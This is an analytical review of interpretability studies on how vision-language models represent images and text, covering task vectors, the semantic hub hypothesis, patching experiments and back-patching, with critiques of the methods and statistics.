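A more direct test is to copy a vector from a text prompt into a run on a picture and see whether the model can use it. Luo, Darrell and Bar (2025) did this with task vectors in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*. When a text-only model gets a few worked examples, such as "Greece: Athens", it has to infer the task, which here is to name the capital. Earlier research found that the vector at a single token near the end of the prompt, called the task vector, summarizes the task.

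Luo and colleagues gave a VLM five text examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, and saved the vector at one layer for the token that separates the last question from its answer. They then gave the model only a picture that identifies a country, with no examples or instructions, and replaced the vector at the equivalent token and layer with the saved one. If the model names the capital, the vector has carried the task over from text to images. They tested six tasks, including naming an animal's young and the colour of a food, and used separate validation examples to choose the best layer for each model.

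The table shows average accuracy on pictures across the six tasks. Always giving the most common answer among the examples would score 14 percent, and the models scored at most 1 percent when given only the picture.

| Model | Text examples in the prompt | Image examples in the prompt | Task vector from image examples | Task vector from text examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 18% | – | – | 32% |
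| Mantis-Fuyu | 9% | 18% | 20% | 31% |
| Idefics2 | 18% | 43% | 31% | 51% |

LLaVA-1.5 can't learn from image examples, so it has no scores in the image-example columns. Mantis-Fuyu has no pre-trained image encoder, so its results suggest that task vectors can work across formats even in a model that learned from images and text together.

In Idefics2, the text vectors' average lead over image examples comes almost entirely from one task, naming an animal's young, where accuracy was 62 percent with the text vector and 12 percent with image examples in the prompt. Over the other five tasks, the image examples did slightly better, at 49 percent compared with 48.

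When the prompt gave text examples followed by a picture, the models often just described the picture, even though the examples should have produced the same task vector. They could apply that vector to a picture when the researchers inserted it, but they often failed to do so on their own. A representation can therefore work for both formats without the model normally using it for both.

Luo and colleagues also took task vectors from the text-only backbones and inserted them into the VLMs. These worked slightly better than the VLMs' own text vectors, with 37 percent accuracy in LLaVA-1.5 and 52 percent in Idefics2. The backbone and VLM vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.95 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.89 for Idefics2. Mismatched pairs still averaged 0.58, so a raw cosine can be misleading without a baseline. The transfer is good evidence of reuse because the backbones formed their vectors without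 any training on images.

In normal runs on Idefics2, text and image examples also led the model through similar stages. For the task of naming capitals, the vector at the last separator could be decoded as the separator itself for about the first half of the layers, as a word for the task, such as "headquarters", for the next 40 percent, and as a city for the last 10 percent. In a middle layer, the task vectors clustered by task regardless of format, while the vectors of the examples themselves clustered much more by format. Whether representations have converged therefore depends on the token as well as the layer.

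A task vector encodes what to do with a picture but not what the picture shows. The vector for naming capitals contains "capital of" and not "Greece", so the model still has to identify the country from the picture, perhaps with components it doesn't use for the country's written name. This limits what task vectors can explain about the paired tasks in the circuit experiments. The question is in text in both variants of those tasks, so a shared task representation would be unsurprising. In three of the five tasks, the circuit search also misses components that only encode the task, so the circuits could barely overlap even if the task vector were fully shared.

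### Pictures and the words for them

In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) looked at content instead. They propose that a model represents inputs with similar meanings close together, whether they are in English, Chinese, code or pictures, and processes them in this common space. The name comes from a neuroscience theory that one region of the brain integrates information from the different senses.

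Their measure has the baseline that a raw similarity score lacks. An image and its caption count as evidence for the hub only if

cos(image, own caption) > cos(image, another caption)

One test used 1,000 captioned photographs to measure, in each layer, how much more similar the vectors for a matching image and caption were than those for the average mismatched pair. Matching pairs were closer in both LLaVA-7B and Chameleon-7B, although neither model's training explicitly rewards such similarity. The result would be positive even if matching pairs were only slightly closer, so it shows that the vectors share some content, but not that they are nearly the same.

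Wu and colleagues also showed LLaVA plain red, green, blue and black pictures and found the word in the model's vocabulary closest to each image token. In some middle layers, the closest word was the name of the colour for just over 20 percent of the tokens. That is far more than chance for a vocabulary of many thousands of words, but most tokens were closer to some other word, even in pictures this simple.

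Their intervention tested whether the model can use such a vector. They gave Chameleon a picture with two colours and, from a given layer onwards, replaced the vectors of all patches of one colour. Each replacement was the output vector for the name of a third colour minus the output vector for the name of the original colour. They asked the model which two colours were in the picture. An answer counted as correct only if it named both the new colour and the unchanged one, so making the model more likely to say the new colour would not have been enough. At the best layer, the model answered correctly in more than 80 percent of 48 cases.

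The result shows that Chameleon can use a vector made from words in place of one made from a picture, but not that it represents colours in pictures in that form. A decoder trained on text can already process words, so it may have processed the inserted vector as a word in the middle of a picture. Wu and colleagues reply that the model had never encountered such a mixture, and that the inserted vector stayed constant across layers, whereas an ordinary word's vector changes. Replacing the word "green" in a text with the vector for a green patch would be a more convincing test, because it could only work if the components that process the word can use what the model computes from pictures.

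### Separate cones

Shukor and Cord found that image and text tokens remain far apart throughout the language model. Vectors in a language model tend to point in roughly the same direction, forming a narrow cone, but text tokens formed one cone and image tokens another. When they averaged each input's tokens, the similarity between images and text was only about 0.1 in Vicuna, a frozen text-only model, and 0.15 in a version of LLaVA-1.5 whose language model they also froze. They conclude that the model never completely translates images into text.

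These low similarities are compatible with the semantic hub. Suppose each vector is the sum of a part that depends only on the format and a part that depends only on the content:

image vector = m_image + c

text vector = m_text + c

If the two format parts each have length 3, the content part has length 1, and all three are at right angles, a picture and its matching text have a cosine similarity of 0.1. A picture and text with unrelated content have a similarity of 0. The two formats form clearly separate cones, even though the model represents their content in exactly the same way. Subtracting each format's average vector would reveal this shared representation.

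Real models are unlikely to be this simple, but the example shows why the low similarity doesn't settle the question. It also shows why Wu and colleagues could find common content in Chameleon, which was trained on both formats together. *The Narrow Gate* (Serra et al., 2025) reports that image and text vectors are more separated in such native models than in others. Training on both formats from the start therefore doesn't seem to merge the cones, just as it didn't increase the overlap between the circuits in Gemma 3.

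Image and text representations are also more similar in what each layer adds to the residual stream than in the residual stream itself. The similarity between image and text attention outputs, measured before they enter the residual stream, reached 0.45 in Vicuna and 0.58 in the version of LLaVA. Shukor and Cord think that each layer moves the image and text cones slightly closer together. But attention might also add nearly the same vector to every token, regardless of content. Ruling this out would require a comparison with mismatched image-text pairs.

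Across checkpoints and versions of LLaVA-1.5, models with more similar image and text representations scored better on questions about pictures and described fewer objects that weren't there. This is some evidence that the representation gap contributes to the accuracy gap. But training could improve similarity and accuracy independently, so the correlation doesn't show that bringing the representations closer together would make a model more accurate.

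### Rich in meaning from the start?

*Process then Retrieve* argues that image tokens are already rich in meaning when they enter the decoder, although the rising curves suggest that the tokens become similar to text only in late layers. It cites *LatentLens* (Krojer and colleagues, 2026), which found that image tokens at the decoder's input resemble text tokens from later layers more than those from early layers.

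Both findings can be true, because one compares images and text within the same layer and the other compares them across layers. Suppose an image token never changes, while the text tokens gradually move towards it. Their similarity within the same layer might rise from 0.1 in layer 2 to 0.5 in layer 20, and this "late alignment" would come entirely from changes in the text tokens. Comparing every layer's image tokens with every layer's text tokens would distinguish this case from one where the image tokens change.

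Some evidence suggests that text tokens change more than image tokens. Shukor and Cord found that text tokens change drastically in the first layers, while image tokens change much less throughout. In PaliGemma-3B, an adapter model with 18 layers, *Process then Retrieve* reports that image tokens stay very similar from one layer to the next, though the similarity falls to about 0.91 late in the model. But small changes add up. If each of the 17 steps between layers had a similarity of 0.95 and turned the vector in an unrelated direction, the first and last vectors would have a similarity of only 0.95¹⁷, or about 0.42.

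Two other facts make it plausible that image tokens already contain a lot of information when they enter the language model. They have passed through an image encoder, while a word's embedding comes straight from a lookup table. And in Cohen and colleagues' experiment with frozen visual tokens, LLaVA-MORE could often identify the subject of a picture from the encoder's output alone.

Two further experiments in *Process then Retrieve* are weaker evidence. The first identified each token's nearest neighbours at the decoder's input. The neighbours of "car" were mostly variants of the same word, while those of an image patch showing a blueberry were visually similar patches in the same picture. This shows that the encoder groups similar patches, but it doesn't show that the patch vectors resemble the vectors for the corresponding words.

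In the second experiment, the researchers replaced eight image tokens per picture with the most similar words from the caption. The model then attended more to those positions, which they attribute to words needing more processing than image tokens. But a decoder that learned mostly from text might attend more to anything that looks like a word. Inserting unrelated words would show whether the meaning matters.

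### Early vectors in late layers

The main evidence in *Process then Retrieve* that image tokens hardly change comes from patching. The researchers asked PaliGemma-3B how many objects were in a picture. They saved the image tokens' vectors from layers 2 to 4, replaced the same tokens' vectors in layers 15 to 17 with them, and measured how much this changed the next-token probabilities. They then did the same with the text tokens. The table gives the average KL divergence.

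| Model | Early image vectors in late layers | Early text vectors in late layers |
|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma-3B | 0.20 | 34.23 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 0.01 | 11.36 |
| PaliGemma2-10B | 0.28 | 40.89 |

The researchers conclude that image tokens are fully processed when they enter the decoder, while text tokens need the network's full depth, but the two columns aren't a fair comparison. The text patch covers every token after the image, apparently including the last one, from which the model produces its answer. Replacing that token's vector with the same token's vector from an early layer removes the answer the model has computed, so the prediction would collapse even if all the other text tokens had been fully processed by layer 4.

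The image patch has the opposite problem. An image token can affect the answer only if another token attends to it in a later layer, and layers 15 to 17 are the last three in PaliGemma-3B. By then, the information needed for the answer may already have moved to other tokens, as Che and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. If the same happens in PaliGemma-3B, replacing the image tokens in these layers with almost anything would have little effect, so a low divergence would not be evidence that their vectors had stayed the same.

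The other patching results fit this explanation. Putting early image vectors into the middle layers of PaliGemma-3B produced a divergence of 0.89, more than four times as high as in the late layers. We would expect a larger effect in the middle layers if the model reads image tokens mainly there, but little difference between layers if the tokens didn't change. Alternatively, the vectors may change only slightly, and the effect may be larger in the middle layers because more layers remain to read them.

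Text vectors from the middle of PaliGemma2-10B also worked well in its last layers. With vectors from layers 18 to 22 of 42, the logit of the right answer fell by only 0.21, compared with 16.70 for vectors from layers 2 to 6. Text tokens therefore don't seem to need all of this model's layers. If the answer depended on the picture, the necessary information must have reached the text tokens by about halfway, which would explain why the late image tokens had so little influence. But in Qwen2-VL-2B, text vectors from layers 10 to 12 of 28 still lowered the logit by 13.50, so the information may arrive later in that model.

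These logits are only a rough guide, because they don't always agree with the loss, a measure of error. Early image vectors raised the right answer's logit in Qwen2-VL-2B by 0.65, which the researchers call a slight improvement, but the loss also rose, from 19.58 to 20.18. Early text vectors caused what they call a collapse, but the loss fell from 19.57 to 12.09.

A control that replaces the late image tokens with vectors from a different picture would separate the two explanations. If the prediction still barely changed, the model would no longer be using the picture at that depth. If it changed much more than with the early vectors from the original picture, those early vectors would have to contain much of what the late layers need. Without this control, the patching doesn't show that image tokens stay the same across layers, although they may well be rich in meaning from the start.

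### From vectors to circuits

Some convergence is inevitable. If the answer is "2" for both a list and a picture, the last token's vector must end up close to the output vector for "2" in both cases, however the model counted. Similarity in the middle layers is more informative because a shared answer doesn't require it, though the model could still have used different heads and neurons to produce it for each format.

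Similar vectors could still be evidence that the model's next steps are the same, since the same weights produce the same output from the same input. But this holds only if the vectors match in everything the next layer uses, and attention heads also use information from other tokens. Even if the last token's vector were identical for a list and a picture, a head at that position could produce different outputs because the earlier tokens would be words in one case and image patches in the other.

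Dissimilar vectors are equally poor evidence of separate circuits, because a component reads only part of a vector. A typical attention head copies information from a space of 128 dimensions, while the full vector may have 3,584. If an image vector and a text vector were identical in those 128 dimensions and unrelated in the rest, their cosine similarity would be about 0.04 (128/3,584), assuming all dimensions were equally large. The head would still copy the same information from both. The similarities of 0.1 and 0.15 between the two cones are therefore compatible with many shared components, and Shukor and Cord found considerable overlap between the weights that images and text activate in these models.

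To connect representations with circuits, researchers need to find the part of a vector that a circuit uses and swap only that part between formats. For counting, they could take the part that encodes "3" when the model sees a picture of three trees and copy it into the model's vector for a text list of two trees. If the model then answered "3", and the same attention heads carried the number to the last token as in an ordinary list, the two formats would share both a representation and the components that use it. If the model answered "3" but different heads carried the number, the formats would share only the representation.

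## Moving late image representations into earlier layers

Image tokens come to resemble the matching text only in late layers, after later tokens have received most of the image information they use. Nikankin and colleagues suspected that this delay causes some of the errors on images. To test this, they copied the image tokens' late-layer vectors into earlier layers, where the vectors could still affect how the model processes the rest of the prompt. The method, called back-patching, comes from research on text-only models that fail two-step questions, and it needs no extra training.

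*Getting to the Point* (2026) supports the idea that image information must be available by a certain layer to affect a VLM's answer. It examined VLMs that had learned either to state a count directly or to point to each object first. In both cases, replacing the visual tokens' vectors could change the count only up to a layer that varied with the model and its training.

### Two runs on one picture

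For counting in Qwen2-VL, back-patching worked best with three layers centred on layer 20 as the source and three centred on layer 15 as the destination. It takes two runs:

1. The researchers run the model on a picture and the question "How many trees are in the image?" They save the vectors of all visual tokens at layers 19, 20 and 21.
2. They run the model on the same prompt again. At layers 14, 15 and 16, they overwrite the visual tokens' vectors with those saved from layers 19, 20 and 21. The model then continues as usual.

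The visual token vectors at the output of layer 16 have already been through layer 21, so layers 17 to 21 process them a second time. This adds five layers of processing to the usual 28.

The image comes before the question, and tokens can't draw on later text, so the saved vectors contain nothing about the question. For example, they can't hold a count of trees made in response to it. If back-patching helps, it must be because the late vectors are more useful in general than the earlier ones they replace.

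Nikankin and colleagues tried windows of one, three and five layers, with many combinations of source and destination. The next table gives the best setting for each model and task, with the window size in brackets.

| Model (layers) | Counting | Arithmetic | Colour by position | Factual recall | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B (28) | 20→15 (3) | 11→7 (3) | 18→15 (1) | 11→6 (5) | 15→5 (5) |
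| Pixtral-12B (40) | 28→23 (5) | 37→10 (5) | 32→22 (5) | 32→18 (5) | 37→19 (5) |
| Gemma-3-12B (48) | 36→5 (3) | 32→5 (1) | 34→24 (1) | 34→20 (5) | 23→3 (5) |

The best settings vary a lot. On arithmetic and factual recall, Qwen2-VL did best with vectors from around layer 11, which is not late in a 28-layer model. In the similar Qwen2.5-VL, the last token doesn't start to collect the count until about layer 15. If Qwen2-VL works the same way on these tasks, later tokens could have used the layer 11 vectors without the move, so the vectors didn't form too late, and some other reason must explain why moving them helped.

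### Gains on the five tasks and on VQAv2

Back-patching raised accuracy on images by 4.6 points on average. The table shows the gains on four of the tasks in percentage points, followed by the share of the accuracy gap each gain closes. Pixtral has no gap to close on counting and colour because it already did better on images than on text.

| Model | Counting | Colour by position | Factual recall | Sentiment |
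|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 4.2 (50%) | 0.6 (5%) | 0.3 (6%) | 2.1 (44%) |
| Pixtral-12B | 1.3 (–) | 4.0 (–) | 2.4 (6%) | 17.8 (62%) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.9 (18%) | 1.5 (5%) | 1.8 (13%) | 5.5 (90%) |

The gain on arithmetic must have averaged about 8 points for the overall average to be 4.6. Eight of the twelve gains in the table are below 3 points. Without Pixtral's 17.8-point gain on sentiment, the overall average would be about 3.7.

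Nikankin and colleagues estimate that back-patching closes about 32 percent of the gap. This seems about right, since dividing the average gain by the average gap gives 36 percent, or 30 percent without the two cases in which Pixtral did better on images. But the share varies widely between tasks. Back-patching closed nearly all of Gemma 3's small gap on sentiment, but only a twentieth of its 30-point gap on colour.

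The researchers also tested the method on 3,000 questions from VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs. Accuracy rose from 65.0 to 68.2 percent for Qwen2-VL, from 62.2 to 66.2 for Pixtral and from 65.7 to 70.3 for Gemma 3, so the method also helps outside the five paired tasks. Because VQAv2 has no text versions of its questions, these results don't show whether the method closes a gap between image and text accuracy.

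### What choosing the best layers could add

The paper describes a search over source layers in the second half of the model and destination layers in the first half, which gives up to 585 combinations of source, destination and window for Qwen2-VL. Seven of the 15 best settings fall outside those ranges, so the actual search must have been broader.

The researchers set prompts aside to test their circuits, but describe no such split for choosing the layers. If they chose the layers on the same pictures they scored, some of the gain is luck. To estimate how much, suppose back-patching is useless but changes whether the answer is right for 10 percent of the pictures, equally often in either direction. With n pictures, the change in accuracy has a standard error of

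√(0.10 / n)

Neighbouring layers give similar results, so hundreds of settings may amount to only about 20 independent attempts. By chance alone, the best of 20 attempts would average about 1.87 standard errors above zero. Pixtral had fewer pictures for counting and colour than the other two models, so the larger estimate in the counting and colour rows is Pixtral's.

| Task | Pictures | Expected gain from luck alone | Reported gains |
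|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 334 or 383 | 3.2 or 3.0 | 1.3 to 4.2 |
| Arithmetic | 1,000 | 1.9 | About 8 on average |
| Colour by position | 497 or 1,925 | 2.7 or 1.3 | 0.6 to 4.0 |
| Factual recall | 1,265 | 1.7 | 0.3 to 2.4 |
| Sentiment | 245 | 3.8 | 2.1 to 17.8 |
| VQAv2 | 3,000 | 1.1 | 3.2 to 4.6 |

This is only a rough guide. Many settings probably lower accuracy, and luck would have to make up that loss before producing a gain, so it would add less than the table suggests. Even so, the gains on counting, colour and factual recall are small enough that luck could account for much of them. Qwen2-VL's gain of 2.1 points on sentiment amounts to about five more pictures answered correctly.

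Luck doesn't explain the average gain on arithmetic or Pixtral's gain on sentiment, and it probably doesn't explain the gains on VQAv2. Back-patching therefore seems to have a real effect, although the average gain of 4.6 points is probably too high. The researchers could get a fairer estimate by choosing the layers using half the pictures and measuring the gain on the other half.

The researchers also repeated the procedure up to ten times on the same picture. Accuracy fell after the first round in all but one combination of model and task, and kept falling. The researchers attribute this to the vectors becoming less and less like anything the model processed in training. Luck may also have contributed, because they had chosen the layers based on results after one round. If some of that gain was luck, we would expect a drop in the second round even if repetition itself did not reduce accuracy.

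### Extra processing or closer alignment

Back-patching makes the vectors of visual tokens more like those of text, but it also puts them through more layers. To separate the two effects, Nikankin and colleagues also back-patched text prompts, copying the late vectors of a list or description into earlier layers. These vectors already represent text, so any gain would have to come from the extra processing. Text gained less than images in roughly 79 percent of cases, which they take as evidence that becoming more like text matters more than the extra processing. The main exception was factual recall in Qwen2-VL and Gemma 3, where text gained more than images in over half of the cases.

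This comparison favours images in two ways. First, accuracy on text often has little room to improve. Pixtral already answers 98.3 percent of the sentiment questions correctly from text, so extra processing could add at most 1.7 percentage points. Text accuracy is above 97 percent in five of the 15 combinations of model and task.

The 79 percent also depends on which format gained more at each pair of layers, not on whether either gained. A setting that lowered accuracy by 1 point on images and 6 points on text would seem to count in favour of alignment, although it helped neither. Such cases could be common if moving vectors between layers disrupts text more than images. *From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision Language Models* (2026) found a difference of this kind in Qwen2.5-VL-3B and two versions of LLaVA-Next. Replacing the outputs of certain calculations at the visual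 tokens often did little harm in early and late layers and more in the middle ones. The same intervention on text tokens was harmful at most depths.

Text might be more fragile because a language model learns to predict the next token at every position, so the late vector at "cup" in a list partly encodes a prediction of the following word. Copying that vector into an early layer could replace information about the cup with that prediction. VLMs typically aren't trained to predict the next image patch, so a picture's late vectors may not have this problem.

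Nikankin and colleagues also point to the layers that worked best. In Gemma 3, the tasks with the largest gains were counting, arithmetic and sentiment, which worked best when image vectors were moved into layers 3 to 5, where they are still relatively unlike text. But these settings also add the most processing, at 31, 27 and 20 extra layers, compared with 10 for colour and 14 for factual recall, so the pattern fits either explanation.

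Another difficulty for the alignment explanation is that the researchers compared image and text vectors within the same layer, but back-patching moves a vector to a different layer. For the explanation to hold, an image vector moved from layer 36 to layer 5 should resemble the text vectors that layer 5 normally receives more closely than the vector it replaces does. It may resemble them less. *Process then Retrieve* cites evidence that image tokens already resemble text from later layers when they enter the decoder. If so, back-patching puts them even further ahead of the text around them.

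A better test would compare settings that add the same number of layers but differ in how much closer they bring the image vectors to the text vectors at the destination layer. If alignment helps, accuracy should rise with the increase in similarity. If accuracy depends only on the number of extra layers, the additional processing is the better explanation. The researchers' search has already produced most of the accuracy figures needed.

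Back-patching is evidence against the claim in *Process then Retrieve* that image vectors hardly change as they pass through the decoder. If they hardly changed in Gemma 3, moving them from layer 36 to layer 5 would have almost no effect. But the claim is based mainly on PaliGemma-3B, and the two models may differ.

### A poor result in LLaVA

In three LLaVA models, Venhoff and colleagues found that back-patching corrected only 13 percent of factual errors, slightly fewer than their random baseline. That baseline inserted the backbone's facts at random positions, while back-patching used only what the VLM had extracted from the picture, so the comparison doesn't show whether back-patching worked better than noise.

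The two studies also can't be compared directly. Nikankin and colleagues searched for the best layers for each task and moved at most five at a time, while Venhoff and colleagues moved a block of 11 layers, fixed in advance for each model. A search might have found a better setting. But Venhoff and colleagues tested only questions that the VLM had answered wrongly, so their test couldn't show whether back-patching also makes correct answers wrong. The 13 percent is therefore compatible with no improvement in overall accuracy, or even a loss.

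Both results suggest that back-patching does little for factual recall. This is a problem for the simplest version of the hypothesis, because factual recall from a photograph is the task where the late formation of image representations seems most likely to matter. Even the late image vectors may differ too much from the vectors for names for the early layers to use them.

### Related methods in 2026

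No one appears to have repeated the experiment with the same models and tasks. *From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision Language Models* (2026) uses related ideas, but to save computation rather than add it. It proposes replacing some of the calculations at the visual tokens with a fixed average for each layer. The results suggest that much of the late processing of a picture is wasted, because the tokens that produce the answer already contain the necessary information. This is compatible with back-patching, which moves the results of that late processing to earlier layers, where they are still available to other tokens.

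If the wasted layers produce something useful, training a model to produce it in earlier layers would take less compute than running the model twice. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026) propose a training method that also makes visual tokens more like text. Their extra loss term rewards the model when the token for a patch of a cat predicts the word "cat". But the loss applies to vectors at the end of the decoder, so it encourages alignment without requiring it in earlier layers. Applying the same loss to middle layers would test more directly whether late alignment causes errors. If it does, early alignment should raise accuracy more than late alignment does.

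The best destination layer probably depends on the task. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* found that in InternVL3.5-4B, as in Qwen3-VL-4B, information about spatial relations passes through the question's tokens before it reaches the last token, while information about an object's identity doesn't. Information that takes this extra step may need to be available in an earlier layer. Using a single destination layer for all tasks would then be a compromise, which may partly explain why the best settings differ so much.

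### What a repair can show

Where back-patching works, the image encoder can't be the sole cause of the errors, because the model gets more answers right in the second run from the same encoder output. Pixtral's gain on sentiment means that for at least 17.8 percent of the pictures, the decoder could produce the right answer but normally didn't.

An intervention can raise a model's score without removing the cause of its errors. Sentiment has only three possible answers, so if Pixtral calls too many pictures neutral, almost any disturbance that makes it say "happy" and "sad" more often could raise its score. Comparing how often it gives each answer before and after back-patching would show whether this happened. Pixtral also gained 4 points on colour. If that isn't mostly luck, it suggests that the method can help even where images have no disadvantage.

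The gains are even weaker evidence of whether the model reuses its text circuits. Back-patching replaces whole vectors at every visual token and doesn't depend on which heads and neurons the circuit search found. It would work the same way if the image and text circuits were identical. The late vectors might allow components that normally process text to process the image, or they might just give the image circuit better input.

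The destination layer makes one of these explanations more likely in some cases. In Gemma 3, image vectors inserted at layer 5 still pass through most of the decoder, including layers that may process the words of a list. In Qwen2-VL, the vectors for counting are inserted at layers 14 to 16, a depth at which the text-only Qwen2.5-7B has nearly completed its running count of a list. If Qwen2-VL counts lists at a similar depth, the moved vectors skip most of the layers that do the counting, and the gain must have another source.

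Researchers could settle this by running the circuit search on back-patched images. If the resulting circuit shared more components with the text circuit than the ordinary image circuit does, and the data parts of the two circuits became interchangeable, back-patching would be making the model reuse its text circuit. If accuracy rose but the overlap stayed the same, the model would be getting better answers from the components it already used for images.
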